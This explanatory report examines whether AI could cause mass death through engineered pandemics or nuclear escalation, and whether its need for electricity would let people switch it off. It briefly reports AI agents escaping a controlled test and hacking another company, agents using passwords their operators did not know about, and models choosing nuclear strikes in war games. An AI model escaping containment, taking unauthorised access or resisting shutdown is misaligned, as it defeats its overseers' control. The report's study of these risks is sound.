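# Whether AI Could Cause Mass Death, and Whether Its Need for Energy Would Prevent It

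## What the two claims say, and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people used to associate with human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising a face. Researchers have argued for decades over whether it could one day cause deaths on a vast scale. The argument became public in May 2023, when hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People outside the field now often make two claims about the matter. The first is that AI could reduce the human population, whether somebody uses it for that purpose or it acts by itself. The second, usually made in reply to the first, is that AI runs on electricity supplied by people, so it would fail as soon as the supply stopped.

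### The claims as people make them

One version of the population claim is a conspiracy theory that a small elite plans to get rid of most of humanity once machines can do the work. The Journal, an Irish news site, checked a Facebook image that paired a photograph of the writer Yuval Noah Harari with the words "We just don't need the vast majority of the population". Facebook users had shared it hundreds of times, often out of context. Even the caption is about whether new technology leaves any need for most people, and it contains no plan to kill them.

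People who worry about AI and mass death tend to fear humans misusing AI more than AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order of worries in a survey of 2,051 adults. These polls measure public concern and are not evidence that the danger is real. Some specialists have estimated the risk. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, gave a chance of more than 10 percent that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That is one person's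 judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against.

The electricity claim is just as easy to find. Debes (2026), in *The only way to slow AI is to stop building power plants*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times, argued that AI will slow down only if it is deprived of electric and computing power. Debes expected AI to defeat any kill switch people could build, and wanted the construction of power plants and data centres to stop immediately. President Trump is less worried. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes him as saying that we "always have something to stop them". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, argues against what is probably the most common form of the idea, that people could just turn AI off if it became dangerous.

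Everyone in this dispute agrees that AI cannot run without power, but they draw different conclusions from this. One is that people could cut the supply in time. Another is that AI would stop running if people were gone, because nobody would repair the grid. A third is that an intelligent AI would foresee this and keep people alive to preserve itself. This third idea is the core of the dependence argument, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* by comparing AI's need for people to people's need for the plants that produce oxygen. Any of these conclusions could be true while the others are false. For example, an AI might be impossible to switch off in an afternoon and still be unable to last ten years without human engineers.

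### A tool, a faulty part or an agent

How much the electricity reply is worth depends on what the AI is doing in the catastrophe.

People who want to kill may use AI as a tool. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, gives the example of a terrorist group, or even a single person, who uses AI-automated research to develop a weapon quickly and in secret. Deliberate harm of this kind is called misuse. The electricity reply barely applies to it, because the attackers can buy power as anyone else does, and the AI has done its part before anyone dies. A virus that has already left the laboratory does not depend on a server. Cutting off the AI would help only while the group still needed its advice.

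AI may also be a faulty part of an already dangerous system. Richards and colleagues warn that if a state built AI into its nuclear strike system, unexpected behaviour by the AI could have drastic consequences, and they count this among the ways AI might contribute to millions of deaths. They think flawed, not very intelligent AI is more likely to do this than a brilliant one, and mention the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which ran on a few conditions stored on tape. Martin puts a similar case, in which automated systems miscalculate and escalate a war, under misuse as well, because people chose to hand over the task. That makes sense if the question is whose decision led to the disaster. But the electricity reply has to treat accidents separately from misuse, because in an accident nobody wants the deaths and the owner would gladly shut the system down. Even then, the shutdown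 can come too late, since a missile in flight does not turn back when the computer that launched it loses power. The argument that AI would spare the people it needs doesn't help either, because a faulty warning program makes no plans that could depend on people.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions on its own instead of only answering questions. A rogue AI is one that acts outside human control, in ways its developers and users did not intend. A comparatively mild case came to light in the summer of 2026, when the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, at first without either company's knowledge, as The Straits Times reported. According to Axios, the agents worked together to compromise the target, the AI platform Hugging Face. That was a computer break-in, far short of mass death. A lethal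 rogue agent would be one whose goal led it to kill people, either because they stood in its way or because it took no account of them. The electricity reply has some force here, because such an agent would need chips and power before, during and after the killing, and its victims would include the people who supplied them.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergency powers in the United States, draws a similar distinction for practical reasons. In cases of misuse or ordinary system failure, the AI has an owner whom the authorities can order to act, though an owner bent on murder may well ignore the order. An AI that has escaped its operators may have no such person, which is why people discuss cutting the electricity mainly in that case.

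Real events could mix the roles. For instance, a cult might deliberately set an agent loose. This would count as misuse because the motive was human, but once the agent was loose, it would matter whether it could keep itself running.

### How many deaths

Mass death is the death of millions of people or more from one connected cause. Extinction is the death of every human, or of so many that the species cannot recover. The range between the two is enormous, and much confusion in public debate comes from people shifting between different outcomes within it.

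The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) reports a slightly higher United Nations figure, 8.25 billion in October 2025, but the difference is too small to matter here. Out of 8.2 billion people, one million deaths is one person in 8,200, and 10 percent is 820 million people. The table compares these thresholds with three of the worst catastrophes on record, using estimates historians commonly give.

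| Event or threshold | Deaths | Share of humanity at the time | The same share of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million deaths today | 1 million | 0.012% | 1 million |
| Influenza pandemic of 1918 | about 50 million | about 3% | about 230 million |
| Second World War | 70–85 million | 3–4% | 250–300 million |
| Black Death, Europe only, 1347–1351 | 25–50 million | roughly 6–12% | 500 million to 1 billion |
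| A tenth of humanity today | 820 million | 10% | 820 million |
| Extinction | everyone, or nearly | 100%, or nearly | 8.2 billion, or nearly |

The figures in the historical rows are rough. Estimates for the 1918 influenza run from about 17 million to 100 million deaths, and those for the Black Death rely on patchy local records, since Europe took no census. The plague probably killed between a third and a half of Europeans, and Europe's population took well over a century to recover. It is the only one of the three events that may have killed a tenth of humanity.

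"Reducing the population", taken literally, is harder than causing mass death, because the population is growing. According to United Nations figures, the world added 69 million people over the year to October 2025. At that rate, a million deaths would offset a little over five days of growth. A catastrophe that killed as many people in one year as the Second World War did in total would leave the population about the same or slightly lower.

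Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. So good evidence that AI could help somebody kill a tenth of humanity would be little evidence that it could cause extinction, even though such a disaster would be worse than any historical one in the table, except possibly the plague.

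### What an AI system is made of

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, in a file that anyone with access can copy. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. The file does nothing by itself; to produce an answer, a computer has to load the weights onto chips and do an immense number of multiplications.

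Most of those chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed for computer graphics and which are good at doing many small calculations at once. Companies house them in data centres, which are buildings full of chips with the power supply and cooling they need. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and a chip that cannot get rid of its heat has to slow down or stop. When a person talks to a leading AI model on a phone, the model is running in a data centre. *Can we just pull the plug?* points out that switching off the phone does not affect the model. The piece is an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

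Companies use the chips for two jobs, training and inference. Training produces the weights. The computers run through vast amounts of data and gradually adjust the numbers until the model does its task well. Blaze Media's *How to power the AI race without losing control* (2026), an opinion column that argues for more electricity and more oversight, describes data centres with tens of thousands of GPUs and training runs that last for weeks or months without a break. In inference, the chips run the finished weights to answer a question or choose an agent's next action, and they must do so again for every answer and action. Inference takes far less computing power than training. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the sites able to run a given model are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites able to create it.

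A power cut therefore stops an AI system's training and inference as soon as any backup supply runs out, and in that sense the electricity claim is correct. But the weights remain on the drive, and there may be copies in other buildings or countries. *You can't just unplug superintelligence* compares this to computer viruses such as the Morris worm of 1988, which kept spreading while people unplugged machines. The comparison works for copying but is weaker for running, because a virus is a tiny program that almost any computer can execute, whereas the largest models need a good deal of specialised hardware.

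How long a system could hold out depends on how much energy it has stored and how much power it draws. Power is the rate at which energy is supplied or used, measured in watts. Energy is an amount, and the usual unit for electricity is the watt-hour (Wh), which is what a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 2,000-watt kettle that boils for three minutes uses 100 Wh. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A data centre that drew one gigawatt continuously for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours). If the grid fails, a site that draws 100 megawatts (100 million watts) and has batteries holding 100 megawatt-hours can run for one hour. If its operators shut down nine tenths of the chips and the cooling load falls in proportion, the same batteries last ten hours.

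AI agents in late 2026 can write and run programs, use online accounts and break into other organisations' computers. Colgan and colleagues note that some have obtained and used passwords and accounts their operators knew nothing about. Agents affect the physical world mostly indirectly, by persuading or paying people to do things or by sending commands to machines that somebody has connected to a network. Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI trying to cause human extinction would need both control over key physical systems and the ability to persuade people to help it.

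## Engineered pandemics and the help AI could give

Most assessments of AI misuse put biology first, because a contagious agent spreads by itself. A bomb kills only the people near it, so killing ten times as many takes roughly ten times as many bombs. But if each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round of transmission, which takes about a hundred days if rounds are five days apart. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or keep away from each other. Even so, COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, and probably at least twice that many in total, which is mass death but nowhere near extinction.

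Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biologist, worries most about biological weapons because they are so destructive and so hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Amodei fears that AI will lend expertise to people who want to kill and don't know how. But successful attacks have been very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* puts this down to motive and skill seldom meeting: most people have no wish to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the training. Contagion also puts off attackers with something to lose, since the disease can come back to their own side. (The Soviet Union worked on contagious weapons anyway.)

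### Where an attack can fail

An attacker has to know what to make and how, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work, find out whether the product works, and release it. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. As an illustration, if half of the attackers who reached each stage got through it, about 3 percent would succeed, and help that guaranteed success at one stage would only double that to 6 percent. If one stage stopped 99 attackers in a hundred, the same help there would multiply the overall chance by a hundred. Much of the dispute about AI and biology is therefore about which stage is hardest.

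AI helps most by providing knowledge. Early sceptics argued that a chatbot offers nothing a search engine doesn't. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that getting a fully assembled answer is starkly different from hunting for the pieces, probably without success. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, said one chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. According to SFist's summary of New York Times reporting, the companies said such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

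AI can help less with the other stages because they involve physical work. A chatbot can advise on materials and look at a photograph of an experiment, but it can't supply the materials or do the experiment, and a seller can refuse an order. Laboratories run by AI could let it do experiments, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists them among its concerns. Testing is slow, dangerous to the attacker and hard to hide. The review also raises concerns about models that predict how a pathogen would spread or cause disease. These could make some testing unnecessary, but an attacker who skipped the experiments would be relying on an unchecked prediction. AI can also help plan a release, but the people carrying it out can still lose their nerve, make mistakes or get caught.

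### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a group that wanted mass death and had the money to pursue it. By the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, its own laboratories, and assets estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. A former graduate student in biology led its work on germ weapons. Between 1990 and 1995 members tried several times to release biological agents in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died as a result. Neighbours complained about the smell after one attempt in 1993, and scientists later found that the bacterium the cult had sprayed was a harmless vaccine strain.

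Nerve gas worked better for the cult. It killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. But the factory meant to make the gas by the tonne never ran properly.

A chatbot might well have caught Aum's mistake about the strain. It's harder to see how it would have fixed the cult's other troubles, which included accidents, haste, fear of the police and a leader who valued loyalty over competence. Sceptics can fairly say that Aum had money and scientists and still did not get past the practical stages. Those who are more worried reply that a group with the same intentions would now have expert advice whenever it wanted, and would need fewer recruits. One case from thirty years ago can't settle the question, so researchers have tried to measure AI's help directly.

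### Test scores

The most widely used measure is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker scores only by picking all the true ones and no false ones, which is partly why even specialists do badly.

| Who answered | Questions fully right |
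|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | about 22% |
| Novices with AI models from 2025 | 28% |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone, early 2025 | 43.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra alone, November 2026 | about 61% |

The first two figures come from Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* and the third from *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The o3 model beat 94 percent of the virologists, according to METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems. The last figure is from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It is for a version without the model's usual biological filters and excludes questions the model refused to answer. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no sudden jump in biological ability. Less famous companies' models also score high. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 52 percent for a model called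 Beam, level with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The risk of misuse depends on how much of a model's knowledge reaches the user, which the model's own score doesn't measure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On four of the eight sets of tasks, the researchers could compare the novices with experts who had no AI, and the novices with AI did better on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' relative ability. Perhaps the most telling result is that the models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, which means the novices weren't getting all the help the models could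 give.

### At the laboratory bench

Unlike that study, a trial run by the non-profit Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 had participants do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked without a teacher on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus. The virus was harmless. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

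Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The group with AI still did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in keeping human cells alive and growing, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent. A gap that large would turn up by chance about six times in a hundred if AI made no difference. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI lowers the chance) to 2.62.

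The main result is weaker evidence than it looks because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, their main comparison would have missed a doubling of the odds of finishing about two times in three. The trial therefore makes an enormous effect from 2025 models unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

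A model can outscore virologists on a test and still do little for a beginner, partly because experts wrote the test questions, and each question already describes the problem clearly. A novice has to notice that something is wrong and describe it, often without the vocabulary. Novices also can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A mistake that would lose one mark on a test can waste a week in a laboratory. Errors also accumulate. Someone who gets each of 20 steps right 95 percent of the time finishes the whole sequence without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time. Some things are also easier to show than to describe, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

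### The argument over hands-on skill

Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down and is usually learned through practice. Many sceptics see the need for it as the main obstacle to engineering a pandemic. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the same premise, that untrained people more often lack skill than knowledge.

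In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four other SecureBio scientists say they think the term “tacit knowledge” is used for too many different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure reliably in weeks to months. They think learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has written about takes years, but they doubt that every dangerous project needs that kind of judgement. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that thousands of students, including high-schoolers, enter a yearly competition in engineering living things.

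In the Active Site trial, more than half of the novices learned to grow cells, even without AI, which supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But only about one in seventeen finished the core tasks, after up to 156 hours in an equipped and stocked laboratory. A secret group would also have to work without most of the teachers, suppliers and safety officers that students rely on. Completing a whole project therefore still looks like a strong barrier, even though basic technique looks like a weak one.

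The trial's result may not hold for the models people use now, which are several generations newer than those available when it ended in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also studied only beginners. Someone with a few years of training can ask better questions and spot a wrong answer, so AI may help that person more than a novice, but published laboratory trials have barely covered this group. More help from AI would not increase attacks proportionally, though. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied the success rate by five, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double.

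### What the companies concluded, and what they block

AI companies publish a system card with each major model that reports the model's tests and risks. Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It meets the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to create new weapons. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the models as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2, with some uncertainty.

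The company reached the same verdict on the second threshold for version 5.2 in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the tests behind it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Expert teams had 16 hours to work with the model on research scenarios, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed it. His complaint is fair, since the decision rests on the judgement of a few experts the company chose.

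OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's scheme, a "High" model could give people with basic training meaningful help with known threats, while a "Critical" model could, for example, help experts create dangerous new ones. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the model belongs in "Critical" but is not sure. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. These ratings do not mean that a company has seen a novice make a weapon. The companies tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help a novice do so.

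Under those safeguards, Fable 5.2, the version of Anthropic's top model that anyone can use, now blocks most biology research tasks and passes the requests to a less capable model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Biomedical organisations can apply through a vetting programme to use Mythos, which has looser limits (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Because such filters also stop honest scientists, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on the earlier Fable 5 by about 85 percent in August, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

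Companies also look for misuse in their records. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed in which users hid their countries while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Such requests are evidence of interest, but they don't show that anyone could have carried out the work. All these controls depend on the company running the model on its own machines, so governments have to decide separately what to ask of developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

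### Who should be able to design biology with AI

Some AI models work on genetic and protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and can propose new ones. Biologists want them for medicines and vaccines, but an attacker could use the same ability. Policymakers could once treat these models as specialist tools for specialist users, but that is getting harder. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can run parts of the design process for people who could not operate the tools themselves, and that let experts try many more designs than before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that these models can design new proteins without calling on a specialist model at all.

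A rule that covered only specialist tools would therefore miss some of the most capable designers. Governments could instead require vetting for certain uses of any model, or restrict the most sensitive training data. Either would burden a large amount of useful research to stop a very small number of people, whose designs would still have to get through every later stage before they could hurt anyone. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own.

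### Defences

Attackers have to get past every stage, so making any stage harder can help defenders. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker. A state can mostly get both for itself, so other states have to deter it.

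DNA synthesis screening controls the supply of materials. Many laboratories now order DNA from companies that make it from a written sequence, instead of copying genes from living samples. A company that screens compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is, and a person reviews anything suspicious. The check applies regardless of how much the customer knows or whether that knowledge came from a doctorate or a chatbot. AI-designed sequences also raise the question of whether regulators should base the rules on lists of known agents or on what a sequence would do.

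If prevention fails, speed matters most. Health agencies can test sewage and samples from air travellers, and they can detect an agent nobody was looking for by reading all the genetic material in a sample. In this section's opening example, where infections double every five days, spotting the outbreak 20 days sooner means facing a sixteenth as many new cases. Governments have to pay for such systems even in years when nothing happens. SFist reported in April 2026 that the Trump administration had scaled back some biodefence funding and left important posts empty.

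Scientists designed one of the first COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but the first national vaccination campaigns with fully tested vaccines began only that December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time between. AI can speed up the design of vaccines and antibodies, but design was already quick, so the wait will not shorten much unless testing and production also get faster. Governments can stockpile masks and protective equipment for essential workers, and install equipment to clean indoor air, before anyone has identified the agent, because these measures do not depend on knowing what it is.

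## Nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

Unlike a disease that someone would have to make first, nuclear weapons already exist, so AI could help cause a nuclear war without helping anyone build a weapon. Nine states held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for possible use, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles at high alert.

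### From warning to launch

In a nuclear alert, satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and radars track objects in flight. Officers judge whether the signals indicate an attack and brief a leader, who may have only minutes to choose among options that planners drew up in advance. The order then goes to the crews. Militaries could use AI at any of these stages, and at each one it could make war more likely, even if no AI had the goal of starting one.

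Nuclear warning systems have raised false alarms. In October 1960 a radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty because its signals had bounced off the rising Moon. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, treated the alarm as false because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more. The political scientist Nathan Orlando uses both cases to argue for human control, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian news report. Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, but that is hard to know, since they could have waited for ground radars to confirm the attack.

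Better software might have caught both errors. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that AI could improve how early-warning systems process and verify information. But engineers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks because they have no recordings of real ones. People might also trust a more accurate system too much. Suppose a real attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, and the system gives one false alarm every ten years. About 99% of alarms would then be false. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, about 91% of alarms would still be false. The world would be safer, unless the rarity of alarms made leaders more than ten times as likely to act on one.

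AI can also shape the advice a leader hears. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission, for analysing large streams of data. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, adds that some enthusiasts want AI to help commanders, including the president, select options. The president would still make the decision, but only from options that someone or something else had chosen. AI may not be used this way soon. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work.

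An intercontinental missile takes up to half an hour to arrive, and Orlando estimates that a leader could have as little as three minutes to decide how to respond in the worst cases. Faster analysis by AI could give the leader more time to think. It could also encourage generals to plan for a faster launch, and then their opponents would have to plan for one too.

Prediction is probably more dangerous than speed. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing American use of AI for "left of launch" operations, which means predicting that an enemy is about to fire and disabling the weapons beforehand. A false alarm about missiles in flight is refuted when none land, but a false prediction can't be refuted that way once someone has acted on it, because the pre-emptive strike starts the war. Even accurate AI could increase the risk of nuclear war. ChinaTalk's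 *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, raises the possibility that AI could reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding. A country that expects to lose its hidden weapons has a reason to use them early in a crisis.

Hackers or forgers could also do harm without access to the launch controls. A state that finds an intruder in its warning network during a crisis may conclude that an enemy is disabling the network before a strike. A forged video of a president announcing an attack could have a similar effect if officials believed it for fifteen minutes. AI makes both kinds of attack easier, and a third party could carry out either one.

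A government could also automate the launch itself. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. According to former Soviet officers, a small crew in a bunker still had to take the last step. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns of a more aggressive use, in which a government automates its weapons to make its threats more credible. British members of parliament and the public were given a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. They found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when it involved an automated system. A government might therefore automate its weapons to win a confrontation, and would then depend on the software never misreading one. Cutting the power or the communications would be a poor safeguard against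 such a system, since it might treat silence from headquarters as evidence that headquarters had been destroyed.

### War games with language models

Researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they play national leaders or their advisers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player.

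In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than an enemy's cities. Models threatened a full strategic strike in 76 percent of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in every game with a time limit, but in only 17 percent of its open-ended games.

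A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It put 9,514 prompts to eight American and Chinese models five times each, for about 380,000 answers. Roughly half of the 151 underlying scenarios were crises in which the model had to recommend one of five steps, from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to these crises, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

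Some of the gap between 95 percent and 2 percent arises because Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns with two players choosing in each. If each player had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at every choice, nearly half of such games would include a nuclear strike. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules. Payne's games had winners and losers, and in some the player was told that the opportunity might not come again, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation and kept no score.

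Jensen and colleagues found that the models' answers were unstable, which is their most useful finding for anyone thinking of using such a model as an adviser. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The country also mattered. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, a difference that is harder to justify.

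These results don't measure the chance of a real war. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Nothing was at stake for the models, and they may have treated the exercise as the strategy game it resembled. Neither study had people play the same scenarios, so neither can show that the models were more warlike than humans. Lamparth and colleagues did make that comparison in a 2024 game about a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The biggest gap is that nobody has measured how a frightened leader responds to such advice. Newer models may also behave better or worse than these.

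### Promises to keep people in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control the use of their weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The American and Chinese leaders jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India repeated its position at the United Nations in October 2026. Israel and North Korea are not on the list. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic strike if an enemy endangers its command system, but doesn't specify that a machine would carry it out.

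The promises cover less than they appear to. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that states have not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight. Most governments could claim to have kept their promises even if AI issued the warning, ranked the options and set the deadline, and a president then gave approval. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes a stricter minimum, under which leaders would have to know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to ignore it.

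In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution demanding human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command and communications, including any AI in it. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, so the other three abstained. The votes against suggest that these six governments want to keep their freedom to use AI everywhere except in the final decision, though they don't prove that any of them plans to automate anything.

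### How many people a nuclear war could kill

Blast, fire and radiation would kill people in and around the targets, and a larger number might starve afterwards. According to the theory of nuclear winter, if enough soot from burning cities rises above the level where rain forms, it can stay up for years, block sunlight and shorten growing seasons around the world. The most widely cited estimates of the famine come from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues, who assumed that countries would stop trading food.

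| War | Soot reaching the upper atmosphere | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 warheads | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | about 255 million |
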